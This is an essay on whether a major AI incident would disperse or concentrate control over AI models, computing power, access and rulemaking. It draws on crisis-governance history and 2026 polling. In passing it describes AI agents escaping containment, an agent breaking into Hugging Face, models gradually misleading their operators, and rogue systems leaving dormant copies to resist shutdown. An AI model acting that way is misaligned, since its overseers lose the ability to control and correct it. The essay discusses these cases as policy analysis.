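# Scenarios in which a major AI incident disperses control over AI

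## What control over AI is and what dispersing it would mean

A major AI incident is an accident or attack involving AI serious enough to become a leading national political issue. For example, an AI system might shut down a power grid in a cyberattack, or a model might escape its developer's control and do damage before anyone can stop it. Governments, companies and voters would all respond, and their responses could change who controls AI and how many actors share that control.

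Many people expect a major AI incident to leave fewer people in control of AI. They expect a frightened public to turn to the national government, which would turn to the handful of companies that understand the technology, and together the government and those companies would shut everyone else out. The possibility that an incident could disperse control gets less attention. Voters may blame the companies or the government itself. Customers and foreign states may look for AI that neither the US government nor US companies can switch off. A divided Congress may pass nothing, which would leave states and cities to write the rules.

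Control over AI includes the power to run a model, to supply the computing resources it runs on, to grant or cut off access to it, and to write the rules it must follow. Control disperses when more independent actors come to hold one of these powers, and consolidates when fewer do, so the same event can disperse one power and consolidate another. Ten subsidiaries of one company count as one independent actor, and so do ten hosts that must all stop when a single developer tells them to.

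### The four powers

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and whoever has the file and enough hardware can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and users send requests over the internet to the developer or a licensed host, either of which can stop answering. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download. A hospital that downloads Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can run it on its own machines, keep patient records in the building, and continue using it if Alibaba stops publishing models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) compares the difference to that between renting and owning, and adds that nobody can recall weights after their release. This protects both the hospital and a criminal who downloaded the same file. An open-weight model need not be open source. *The ATOM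 Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open-weight models, uses the term for any model with downloadable weights, whatever its licence and however little the developer discloses about it.

Running a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few developers own them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets almost all of its computing power from cloud companies, mainly Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Google also trains models that compete with Claude. A supplier in that position has power over the developer even if it never accesses the developer's weights.

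Both AI companies and governments can cut off access to AI models. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant ran on Claude, while Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Governments mainly use export controls, which legally restrict sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, usually by requiring a licence. American export law also covers "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gains use of controlled technology while in the United States. In June 2026 a US directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at the time.

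An export control of that kind works on a closed model because a government can order the company that runs it to cut off access. A government can stop the next release of an open-weight model, or punish people for using the last one, but the copies already on other people's machines keep working.

The power to write rules is the most familiar of the four. Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, one of several duties listed in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In the United States, both Congress and the fifty states can legislate on AI. Where no national law settles a matter, state laws differ, but Congress can displace them with federal law, which is called preemption. A preemption clause has a scope and sometimes an expiry date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption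 of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have displaced state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the bill targeted laws on the development of AI. A clause limited to development would presumably leave states free to regulate how employers or landlords use the finished product.

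### Three directions, and no change at all

Power can spread among companies, among countries, or from a national government down to states and cities.

Control over AI spreads among companies when more firms can build, host or run capable models. For example, a bank that depended on one American developer could move to an open-weight model, then choose among many hosts or run the model itself.

Control over AI spreads among countries when a government acquires sovereign AI, which it can run and govern without another country's permission. Few governments want to make everything at home. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, describes the usual aim as "agency", meaning dependable access to foreign models and hardware, plus enough domestic capacity to cope if that access fails. The memo also reports that national plans far exceed the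 money and skills behind them, so announcing a national AI project is weak evidence that a country has gained control over AI.

A shift of control from national to state and local government is almost entirely a shift in who makes the rules. A state legislature can ban a use of AI or require an audit, but it can't easily supply a million chips.

Control over AI can disperse among users while the supply of models becomes more concentrated. Lambert and Brand counted derivatives, the models that people make by adapting a published one. They found that the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Each derivative gave somebody a working model, which dispersed control among users, but the underlying models increasingly came from one country. Users who have the weights can keep them, but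 they still depend on Alibaba or its Chinese rival DeepSeek for the next version.

An incident can also leave control where it was. Suppose that Congress holds hearings and the company at fault publishes an apology and a technical account, but a year later the same firms run the same kinds of models on the same clouds under the same laws. Control has neither dispersed nor consolidated. Deadlock in Congress keeps power from being centralised, but it does not disperse control unless a state, a foreign government or a competitor then does something new.

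### Who holds each power in December 2026

The most capable models are closed, and a few American companies run them: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google above all. Their power over access is correspondingly large. Three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American enterprises use in production through developers' interfaces, on an estimate from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that the World Economic Forum article repeats. (The article's author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer, and has a stake in the argument that this is too concentrated.)

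Below that top tier, far more people can run a model, and they mostly run Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand put cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight models at 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Qwen alone had 942 million. Downloads are a rough measure, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it. More importantly, about three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on one good graphics card but are far less capable than frontier models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of the year, a gap comparable to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight models that capable need powerful hardware,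 though, which most people who want to use one will have to rent.

Organizations that use open-weight models will probably rent computing power from one of a small group of companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. All of the five except Meta have cloud businesses. These four rent computing power to the closed developers and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, also offer open-weight models to their customers. A company that switches from Claude to Qwen on Amazon's cloud is no longer subject to Anthropic's control over access, but it still depends on Amazon for computing power.

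Five leading AI developers were using roughly 30% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's use in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates add up to about 6 million, but their ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. Google's 5 million chips make up a quarter of the world's stock, which implies a total near 20 million. That leaves plenty of computing power that could run other people's models, but control over it is hard to disperse because so few companies own it.

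Further up the supply chain, Nvidia supplied most of the computing power of the big American owners other than Google, which relies mainly on chips it designs itself. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source, at least by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI traces this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports after Washington tightened its controls on one of the company's chips. An export control, one of the most centralized uses of state power in AI policy, thus shifted a large market towards a second supplier outside the US government's reach.

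The American executive branch has strong power over access and vaguer power over rules. The Commerce Department lifted its limits on the two Anthropic models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but it kept the legal authority it used to impose them. A presidential order of June 2026 asks companies to show powerful new models to the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework for these reviews is voluntary and unpublished, and the administration has declined to produce key documents about it despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Within the executive branch, authority seems to be moving towards the president's own staff. In November, PBS News reported that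 the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI centre to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026).

States still have their own AI laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase them, and it has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could override the state laws by statute. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive that change but says it may lead to a federal standard.

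On paper, the European Union has more power over AI developers than any American rulemaker. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to do so (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The office can also require a provider to take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

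Regulators may lack the capacity to use these powers. Shortly before the powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. National regulators, who handle much of the rest of the Act, were also behind schedule. By March, only eight member states had told the Commission of their central contact point, which was due the previous August. A change in control that follows an incident was not necessarily caused by it. The powers took effect days after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, but the date was set by the timetable in a law that came into force in 2024.

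### One response, two effects

Suppose that an AI agent empties thousands of bank accounts, Congress fails to agree on a bill, and one large state passes its own law. The law requires anyone who offers an advanced model to the state's residents to pay for an outside audit before each release and to staff an emergency desk around the clock. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and half for one with $40 million. If twelve developers served the state before the law and the seven smallest withdraw, five remain.

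The power to write rules has dispersed, since a state government now has some that no state had before. The power to offer a model to the state's residents has consolidated from twelve companies to five, so customers who dislike the terms have fewer alternatives. Control over the supply of computing power has hardly changed. A newspaper could fairly report the law as a defeat for the federal government, and the five remaining companies might be privately content with it.

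The result depends on how the legislators draft the law. An exemption for developers below a certain revenue would keep most of the twelve in business but would leave their models unaudited. Open weights also complicate the result, because residents could still download a model from a developer that has formally left the state.

The federal government can cause the same kind of side effect without imposing an expensive requirement. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework for reviewing models on 1 August 2026 and previewed it to selected companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, because those labs know what the reviewers will look for and other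 developers have to guess. The framework is voluntary, so a small developer can ignore it, but that becomes harder if a large customer asks whether its model has been reviewed.

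## The view that a crisis concentrates control

People who expect a major AI incident to concentrate control usually point to how governments have behaved in past emergencies. The US federal government grew fastest during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and it kept much of what it gained. If it responds to an AI incident in the same way, it will take new powers and later give back only some of them.

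### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of this pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argues that government power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, which is called the ratchet effect. Higgs divides the process into five stages. Government grows slowly in normal times, expands abruptly when a crisis arrives, stays at the new level while the crisis lasts, and then retreats. In the fifth stage slow growth resumes, but from a higher point than government would have reached without the crisis.

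Higgs cares more about what a government may do than about how much it spends. A government that drafts soldiers gains authority over their labour, whereas one that raises wages to attract volunteers spends more but gains no new authority. Higgs argues that governments turn to commands in an emergency because commands hide costs. Voters could see the cost of paying every soldier a market wage in their taxes, but a draft puts much of that cost on the draftees. Price controls similarly shift costs to sellers. Officials also have unusual freedom in an emergency because the public wants quick action and knows little about the danger.

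The retreat is incomplete partly because agencies, statutes and court rulings outlast the emergency. Higgs, in *Government Growth*, gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. He also thinks crises change what people believe. People who live under wartime controls notice that elections continue and churches stay open, so they stop believing the worst warnings about big government. Some of them build careers on the controls. By 1946 enough Americans had changed their minds for Congress to pass the Employment Act, which committed the federal government to managing the economy. *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) applied the argument to the terrorist attacks of 11 September within three months of the attacks.

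For AI, a ratchet might begin when an AI agent disables part of the power grid and Congress responds by letting the Commerce Department order any data centre to stop running a model. Two years later, Congress might limit that power to the largest data centres but keep the department's new inspectors. The department would then have lost most of its emergency authority but would still have more authority than before the incident.

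### Why the president moves first

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller described the rally effect, in which a president's approval rating tends to jump after a sudden international event that directly involves the country. In Gallup's polls, George W. Bush's approval went from 51% just before the September 11 attacks to 90% two weeks later. Approval can rise even when the president is at fault, as John F. Kennedy's did, to 83%, after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. A rally usually fades within months, but a president can get a lot through Congress in that time. Mueller left out domestic shocks such as riots and scandals because they are as likely to divide the public as to unite it. His definition would cover an AI attack by a foreign state, but probably not an accident at a Californian company.

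A popular president still needs legal authority. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule explain why legislatures tend to provide it. They compare the responses to September 11 and the 2008 financial crisis, and they borrow from the Weimar-era jurist Carl Schmitt the idea that legislatures "come too late". Before a crisis, no party gains much by preparing for a danger that few people can see, so legislatures attend to other business. Once the crisis starts, two chambers with hundreds of members and a committee system can't keep pace. Legislators also can't judge the threat for themselves, because the experts disagree and some of them rely on classified information.

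The executive therefore acts first, using whatever laws it already has. Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that allowed loans but not purchases, so they structured what was in effect a purchase as a loan. The June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models relied on export-control law and looks like another example.

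Next the executive asks Congress for new powers. Posner and Vermeule's rule of thumb is that the executive asks to take three steps and Congress lets it take two. In September 2008 the House rejected the Treasury's $700 billion rescue plan, and markets fell sharply. Two weeks after the original proposal, Congress passed a version that gave the Treasury more power than it had requested, though with more oversight. Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition* sets out a related theory, roughly Higgs's ratchet applied to constitutional law, in which every emergency leaves behind statutes and constitutional understandings that strengthen the executive in normal times too.

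Posner and Vermeule accept that presidents don't always get their way. They find that the Bush administration claimed far more power in 2001 than in 2008, when it deferred to Congress. They think this was because Bush had lost popularity and credibility by 2008, and because a bank rescue has more obvious winners and losers than a response to terrorism. Their account implies that how much power an AI incident shifts to the White House would depend partly on how much the public trusts the president at the time.

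### What is different about AI

Frontier AI is unusually easy to take control of because few companies build it and few own the hardware. A government could start with three companies to reach the most capable American models, whereas it would have to deal with millions of farmers to run agriculture. The machines that run those models sit in large buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity, so officials know where to find them.

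Secrecy matters more for AI than it did for banking. The labs know what their unreleased models can do, and intelligence agencies know what foreign governments are attempting, but most legislators know neither. If a lab and an intelligence agency both tell the president that a model can hack into power stations, Congress has little basis for disagreeing. Many people also expect control to pass to the government and the leading labs together, because neither has all of this information alone.

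The last reason is speed. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that some incidents could move faster than people can make decisions. He plans for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. Responders would have to target what the systems need to keep running: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. In the middle of his three severity classes, they might shut down networks and deny the systems computing power. In the worst, they might cut off electricity and accept catastrophic collateral damage. A company that can switch off its own model still can't order a national network to shut down.

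The need for speed is not always a reason to give the decision to a president, however. For accidents, such as trading agents that collectively run out of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers installed in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock market. A data centre's operator could run one. He reserves deliberate escalation, authorized at the national-security level, for AI systems that actively resist the response. The case for central command is much stronger for those systems than for a malfunction.

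Some researchers doubt that the emergency would be so sudden. IST's *Q&A* (2026), by three authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that people would lose control of AI gradually. A model might withhold information, later mislead its operators, and eventually act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. The paper recommends systematic monitoring instead of a rushed intervention in a crisis. If this is right, legislatures would have longer to act than Posner and Vermeule's account suggests, provided that someone is monitoring the models and tells legislators about problems. But on the paper's five-level severity scale, the ability to reverse the problem starts to break down between the third and fourth levels.

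### Forecasts that the state would take over the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. He thought it absurd that the government would leave superintelligence to a startup, and compared the idea to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected competition with China and the models' growing power to be enough to bring the project about, even without an accident. He imagined that the labs would join more or less voluntarily, perhaps on terms like those of defence contractors, rather than being seized by soldiers.

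Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis offered a milder forecast the same year, in *Soft Nationalization*. They considered a full takeover unlikely and expected the government to gain control gradually through regulation, contracts and security requirements, while the labs remained privately owned.

As of December 2026, the milder forecast looks more accurate. The frontier labs are still private companies, and the government has not merged them into a single project, though Aschenbrenner's deadline is a year or two away. The June directive and the voluntary reviews of new models both fit Cheng and Katzke's description. But the directive's limits lasted only weeks, and a company may still refuse a review. The government has gained influence over the labs without taking responsibility for running them, and it may prefer that arrangement.

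### Calls for central power in 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 produced demands for more federal authority. On 24 August the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, co-hosted an event in response to several containment failures, in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to hold them. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious cases within weeks. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs the group's American work, said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and well-defined government powers to respond. Members of Congress have also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act.

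Arnold wants all this in place before the next major incident, but Posner and Vermeule think legislatures are least motivated to act before one happens. In their essay on "radical optionality", the institute's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue for preparing early because governments need years to build the necessary institutions, information channels and legal authority, and a government that waits for dangerous capabilities will have to improvise. They also want to avoid overregulation in the meantime. Their plan would give the state more capacity to intervene but would not by itself reduce the number of companies that build AI.

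In Britain the prime minister has taken up the subject personally. On 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails that he wants countries to agree on:

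- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, which briefed him, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

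A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions days earlier had also helped prompt the speech. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an urgent investigation and asked for a review of every department's cyber defences. In the days before he addressed the committee, he telephoned or met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to OpenAI's next. This fits the concentration view, which predicts that a frightened government will consult a few companies.

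The proposal itself is harder to classify. It would strengthen national governments against the labs, and Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. But the governments would be those of the G20, and the most capable labs are American. If the compact gave other countries real influence over those labs, the power to write rules would pass from one government to many. Burnham has also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, which would help more of them evaluate models. The compact is still only a proposal, though, and its guardrails would not stop a private company from building or selling AI.

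### How well the history supports the view

Higgs's main cases are wars and a depression in which the American state grew. Anyone who studies only those cases will conclude that crises enlarge the state, because the sample excludes crises that left it unchanged. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), offers Sweden as a counterexample. It stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world.

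Higgs's own figures support Cowen here. War evidently can enlarge a government quickly, but a government can also grow enormously without one. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending rose from 12.7% to 26.2% of GDP in Britain but only from 10.4% to 10.9% in neutral Sweden, which fits the ratchet. Between 1960 and 1980, however, Sweden's spending rose from 31% to 60.1% while the country was at peace. The American figure rose by only 4.4 percentage points over the same period, which included most of the Vietnam War.

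Larger samples give a mixed result. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, followed 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found that economic crises mostly had no statistically significant effect on the size or scope of government. Inflation and currency crises were followed by less regulation over the next ten years. O'Reilly and Powell (2015), in *War and the growth of government*, looked at all wars between 1965 and 2010 and found no systematic effect on government size, but wars did permanently widen the scope of regulation. Wars' effect on regulation matters more for AI than their effect on government size, since the concern is who may run or shut down a model, not how much of GDP the government spends.

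In *Wars, Redistribution, and Civilian Federal Expenditures in the US*, Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori find a substantial ratchet in American taxes and transfer payments from the Second World War but none around the First. They suggest that more people could vote by the 1940s, or that the Depression had changed what Americans thought a just society owed its members. Higgs would readily accept the second explanation. In *Crisis and Leviathan* he discusses the depression of 1893–1896, when the federal government did not expand because the prevailing ideology was against it.

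In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complains that economists treat his idea as a claim about spending alone and reject it for failing to fit every country and period. He limits it to American emergencies since the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, when he thinks the necessary ideological conditions took hold. This is a fair defence of his history, but it makes the ratchet less useful for prediction, because applying it to AI would require knowing beforehand whether the public will want the state in charge.

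Defenders of the concentration view can reply that a catastrophic AI incident would resemble a war more than an ordinary accident. It might involve an opponent that adapts, and the government might have to commandeer data centres or cut off power to whole regions. The wars studied by O'Reilly and Powell would then be a better guide than the financial crises studied by Young and Bologna.

The reply is strongest if the danger continues. The September 11 attacks were over in a morning, but al-Qaeda survived, and fear of another attack kept emergency powers in use for years. Higgs's mechanism needs that time, because people come to accept controls by living under them. A rogue AI system could also prolong an emergency. Gruetzemacher warns that one might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, so that nobody could safely declare the emergency over. If a faulty agent caused a grid failure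 and engineers traced and fixed it in four days, the public would have much less time to get used to emergency rule, and the blame would fall on an American company.

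## The view that backlash disperses control

If an American company's faulty agent blacks out a region for four days, some people will want the government to take charge of the company, while others will want to stop depending on the company. If officials had tested and approved the agent, some people will also trust the government less. On the backlash view, people take power away from whoever they blame, so an incident can leave both the labs and the state with less control over AI.

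### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond to a company or government that lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For example, canceling a subscription is exit, and writing to a senator is voice.

After an AI incident, customers and countries could switch suppliers, either to another closed model or to one they host themselves. The old developer would keep its model and chips but lose control over AI access for those who left.

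Public objections can disperse control when they persuade a legislature to take a power away. Legislators might repeal an emergency statute, require a judge to approve each shutdown order, or forbid the police to use a certain kind of model. Congress restricted the intelligence agencies in the 1970s after investigators exposed domestic spying.

Objections can also succeed without shifting any power. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes an example from June. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the system silently passed requests that looked like attempts at distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) to a weaker model. Researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading its users. Two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and began telling users when this happened, but it kept the power to downgrade their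 requests.

Engineers can also redesign a system so that nobody has to trust a central party. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it has nothing readable to hand over. Technology companies spread it after Edward Snowden disclosed American mass surveillance in 2013. The nearest equivalent in AI is an assistant that runs entirely on its user's device. Redesign is a form of exit, but it may last longer than the others. Customers can return to their old supplier and legislators can pass a repealed law again, but a company that has rebuilt its product around encryption would have to rebuild it again to undo the change.

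Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways lost freight to trucks in the 1960s and still did not improve, because the customers most likely to complain had left and the government covered the losses. Similarly, if the banks and hospitals that can afford their own hardware switch to open-weight models, closed developers could be left with the customers who have the least influence over them.

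### The case for spreading control

The Stimson essay is about the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic at first released it only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies, and in June the government imposed its export control. Stimson objects that a limit on access gives power to whoever sets it. Anthropic could decide which companies got to use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws. The government gained a tool it could use against a dangerous model or a company that had annoyed it, and it moved towards tighter control soon after a public clash over the military's use of Claude.

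Stimson also doubts that such limits work for long, though it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, which would put an open model as capable as Mythos in attackers' hands within about a year. Stimson would rather use that time to fix software faster. The Trump administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

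The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They contrast nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, with resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks an employee into giving up a password. A model can't distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's, and refusing every such request would make it useless to marketers. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect the employee whichever model wrote the message.

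Resilience tends to spread control because so many people have to carry it out. Narayanan and Kapoor rank those who can control an AI system from the most central to the least: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy the applications, and end users. Nonproliferation puts decisions as high on that list as possible, while resilience usually puts them as low as possible. They also favour open models and several competing regulators, partly because a single flaw in a model that thousands of applications rely on exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread among computers that all ran Windows.

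Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, is more suspicious of central authority itself. His programme, d/acc ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), aims to speed up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more power. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues that central authority is often the source of the danger. Buterin thinks government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, and he expects that if a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, a military will probably be responsible. Safety laws would do little to prevent that, since governments usually exempt their own armed forces. He therefore wants defences that work even if nobody trustworthy is in charge, such as better air filtering, secure software, and vaccine recipes that any modern hospital could follow.

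Buterin would also use the law, mainly by making people pay for the damage they cause. He prefers to put liability on users of AI where they can afford it, and also suggests putting it on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. A water company, for example, would then have a strong reason to secure its pumps, and regulators would not need to approve AI models.

These are all arguments that control should disperse, and a frightened government could ignore them. The prediction that control will disperse depends more on whom the public would trust after an incident.

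### Whom Americans trust with AI

Majorities of Americans distrust the companies and the government on AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In both years, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

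Distrust of the government rose overall between 2024 and 2026, but the two parties moved in opposite directions. The share with little or no confidence in the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The obvious explanation is that the White House changed hands between the two surveys. Much of this distrust is therefore probably aimed at whoever holds office, and the pattern could reverse after the next presidential election.

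When pollsters ask about company leaders or "big tech", companies do worse. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% of adults had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey by the University of Southern California, which asked 2,980 Americans whom they trusted to act in society's best interest on the development of data centres. For big tech companies, 71% answered "not at all", compared with 59% for the national government. Data centres use a lot of electricity, so the answers may reflect worries about power bills as much as worries about AI.

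Neither party has much credibility on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job of handling AI. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 31% approved of President Trump's handling of the issue.

Few surveys let people choose somebody other than companies or politicians. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did so in October, by asking people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

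| Entity | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Navigator also advises on political messaging, and the label "independent experts" is flattering, since someone would still have to appoint them. Even so, the most popular choice would give some power to people outside both the labs and the state.

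These surveys measure opinion before a disaster. In the same Navigator survey, only 21% put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, though that was up from 7% in December 2025. Many respondents had probably thought little about who should control AI, and a serious incident could change their minds. Opinion was also unsettled in late 2025, when Fox News asked voters who should steer AI's development. Men and voters over 65 preferred Congress, while women and younger voters preferred the tech industry.

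### Leaving one giant for another

Customers who leave a large supplier often join another one. Hirschman described markets in which every firm has much the same faults, so each firm loses angry customers to its rivals and gains theirs. The customers feel they have done something, but no firm has much reason to improve. The frontier AI market could easily work this way. If an OpenAI agent caused a disaster and half of OpenAI's business customers moved to Google and Anthropic, two companies would hold most of the power that three had held. Frightened customers might be especially reluctant to try a small developer, because they would want a supplier with a large security team.

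Stimson expects countries that fear being cut off from American AI to turn to Chinese AI. That would disperse control by giving the world two strong suppliers instead of one, but a country that simply swapped an American service for a Chinese one would be as dependent as before.

Supporters of the backlash view can reply that the effect on control depends on what people switch to. China can't withdraw a model that another country has already downloaded, and Stimson points out that open models are also cheaper and easier to adapt to local languages and needs. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, even a move between two closed models helps if it breaks up a monoculture, because the next flaw would then expose fewer applications. This reply seems right about the power to run a model, but the same few cloud companies would still control the supply of computing power.

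### When fear of misuse favours the centre

Anger at AI companies can also concentrate control, which is a more serious problem for the backlash view. People who distrust the labs may want somebody strong enough to restrain them, most obviously the national government. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Worry about human misuse is an argument for keeping powerful models away from the public, and open-weight models make that harder. In the same poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

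Many Americans want the federal government involved in regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports that 52% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March 2026 said the federal government, not the states, should take the lead. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a May Fox News poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a group that polls on AI policy, found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one.

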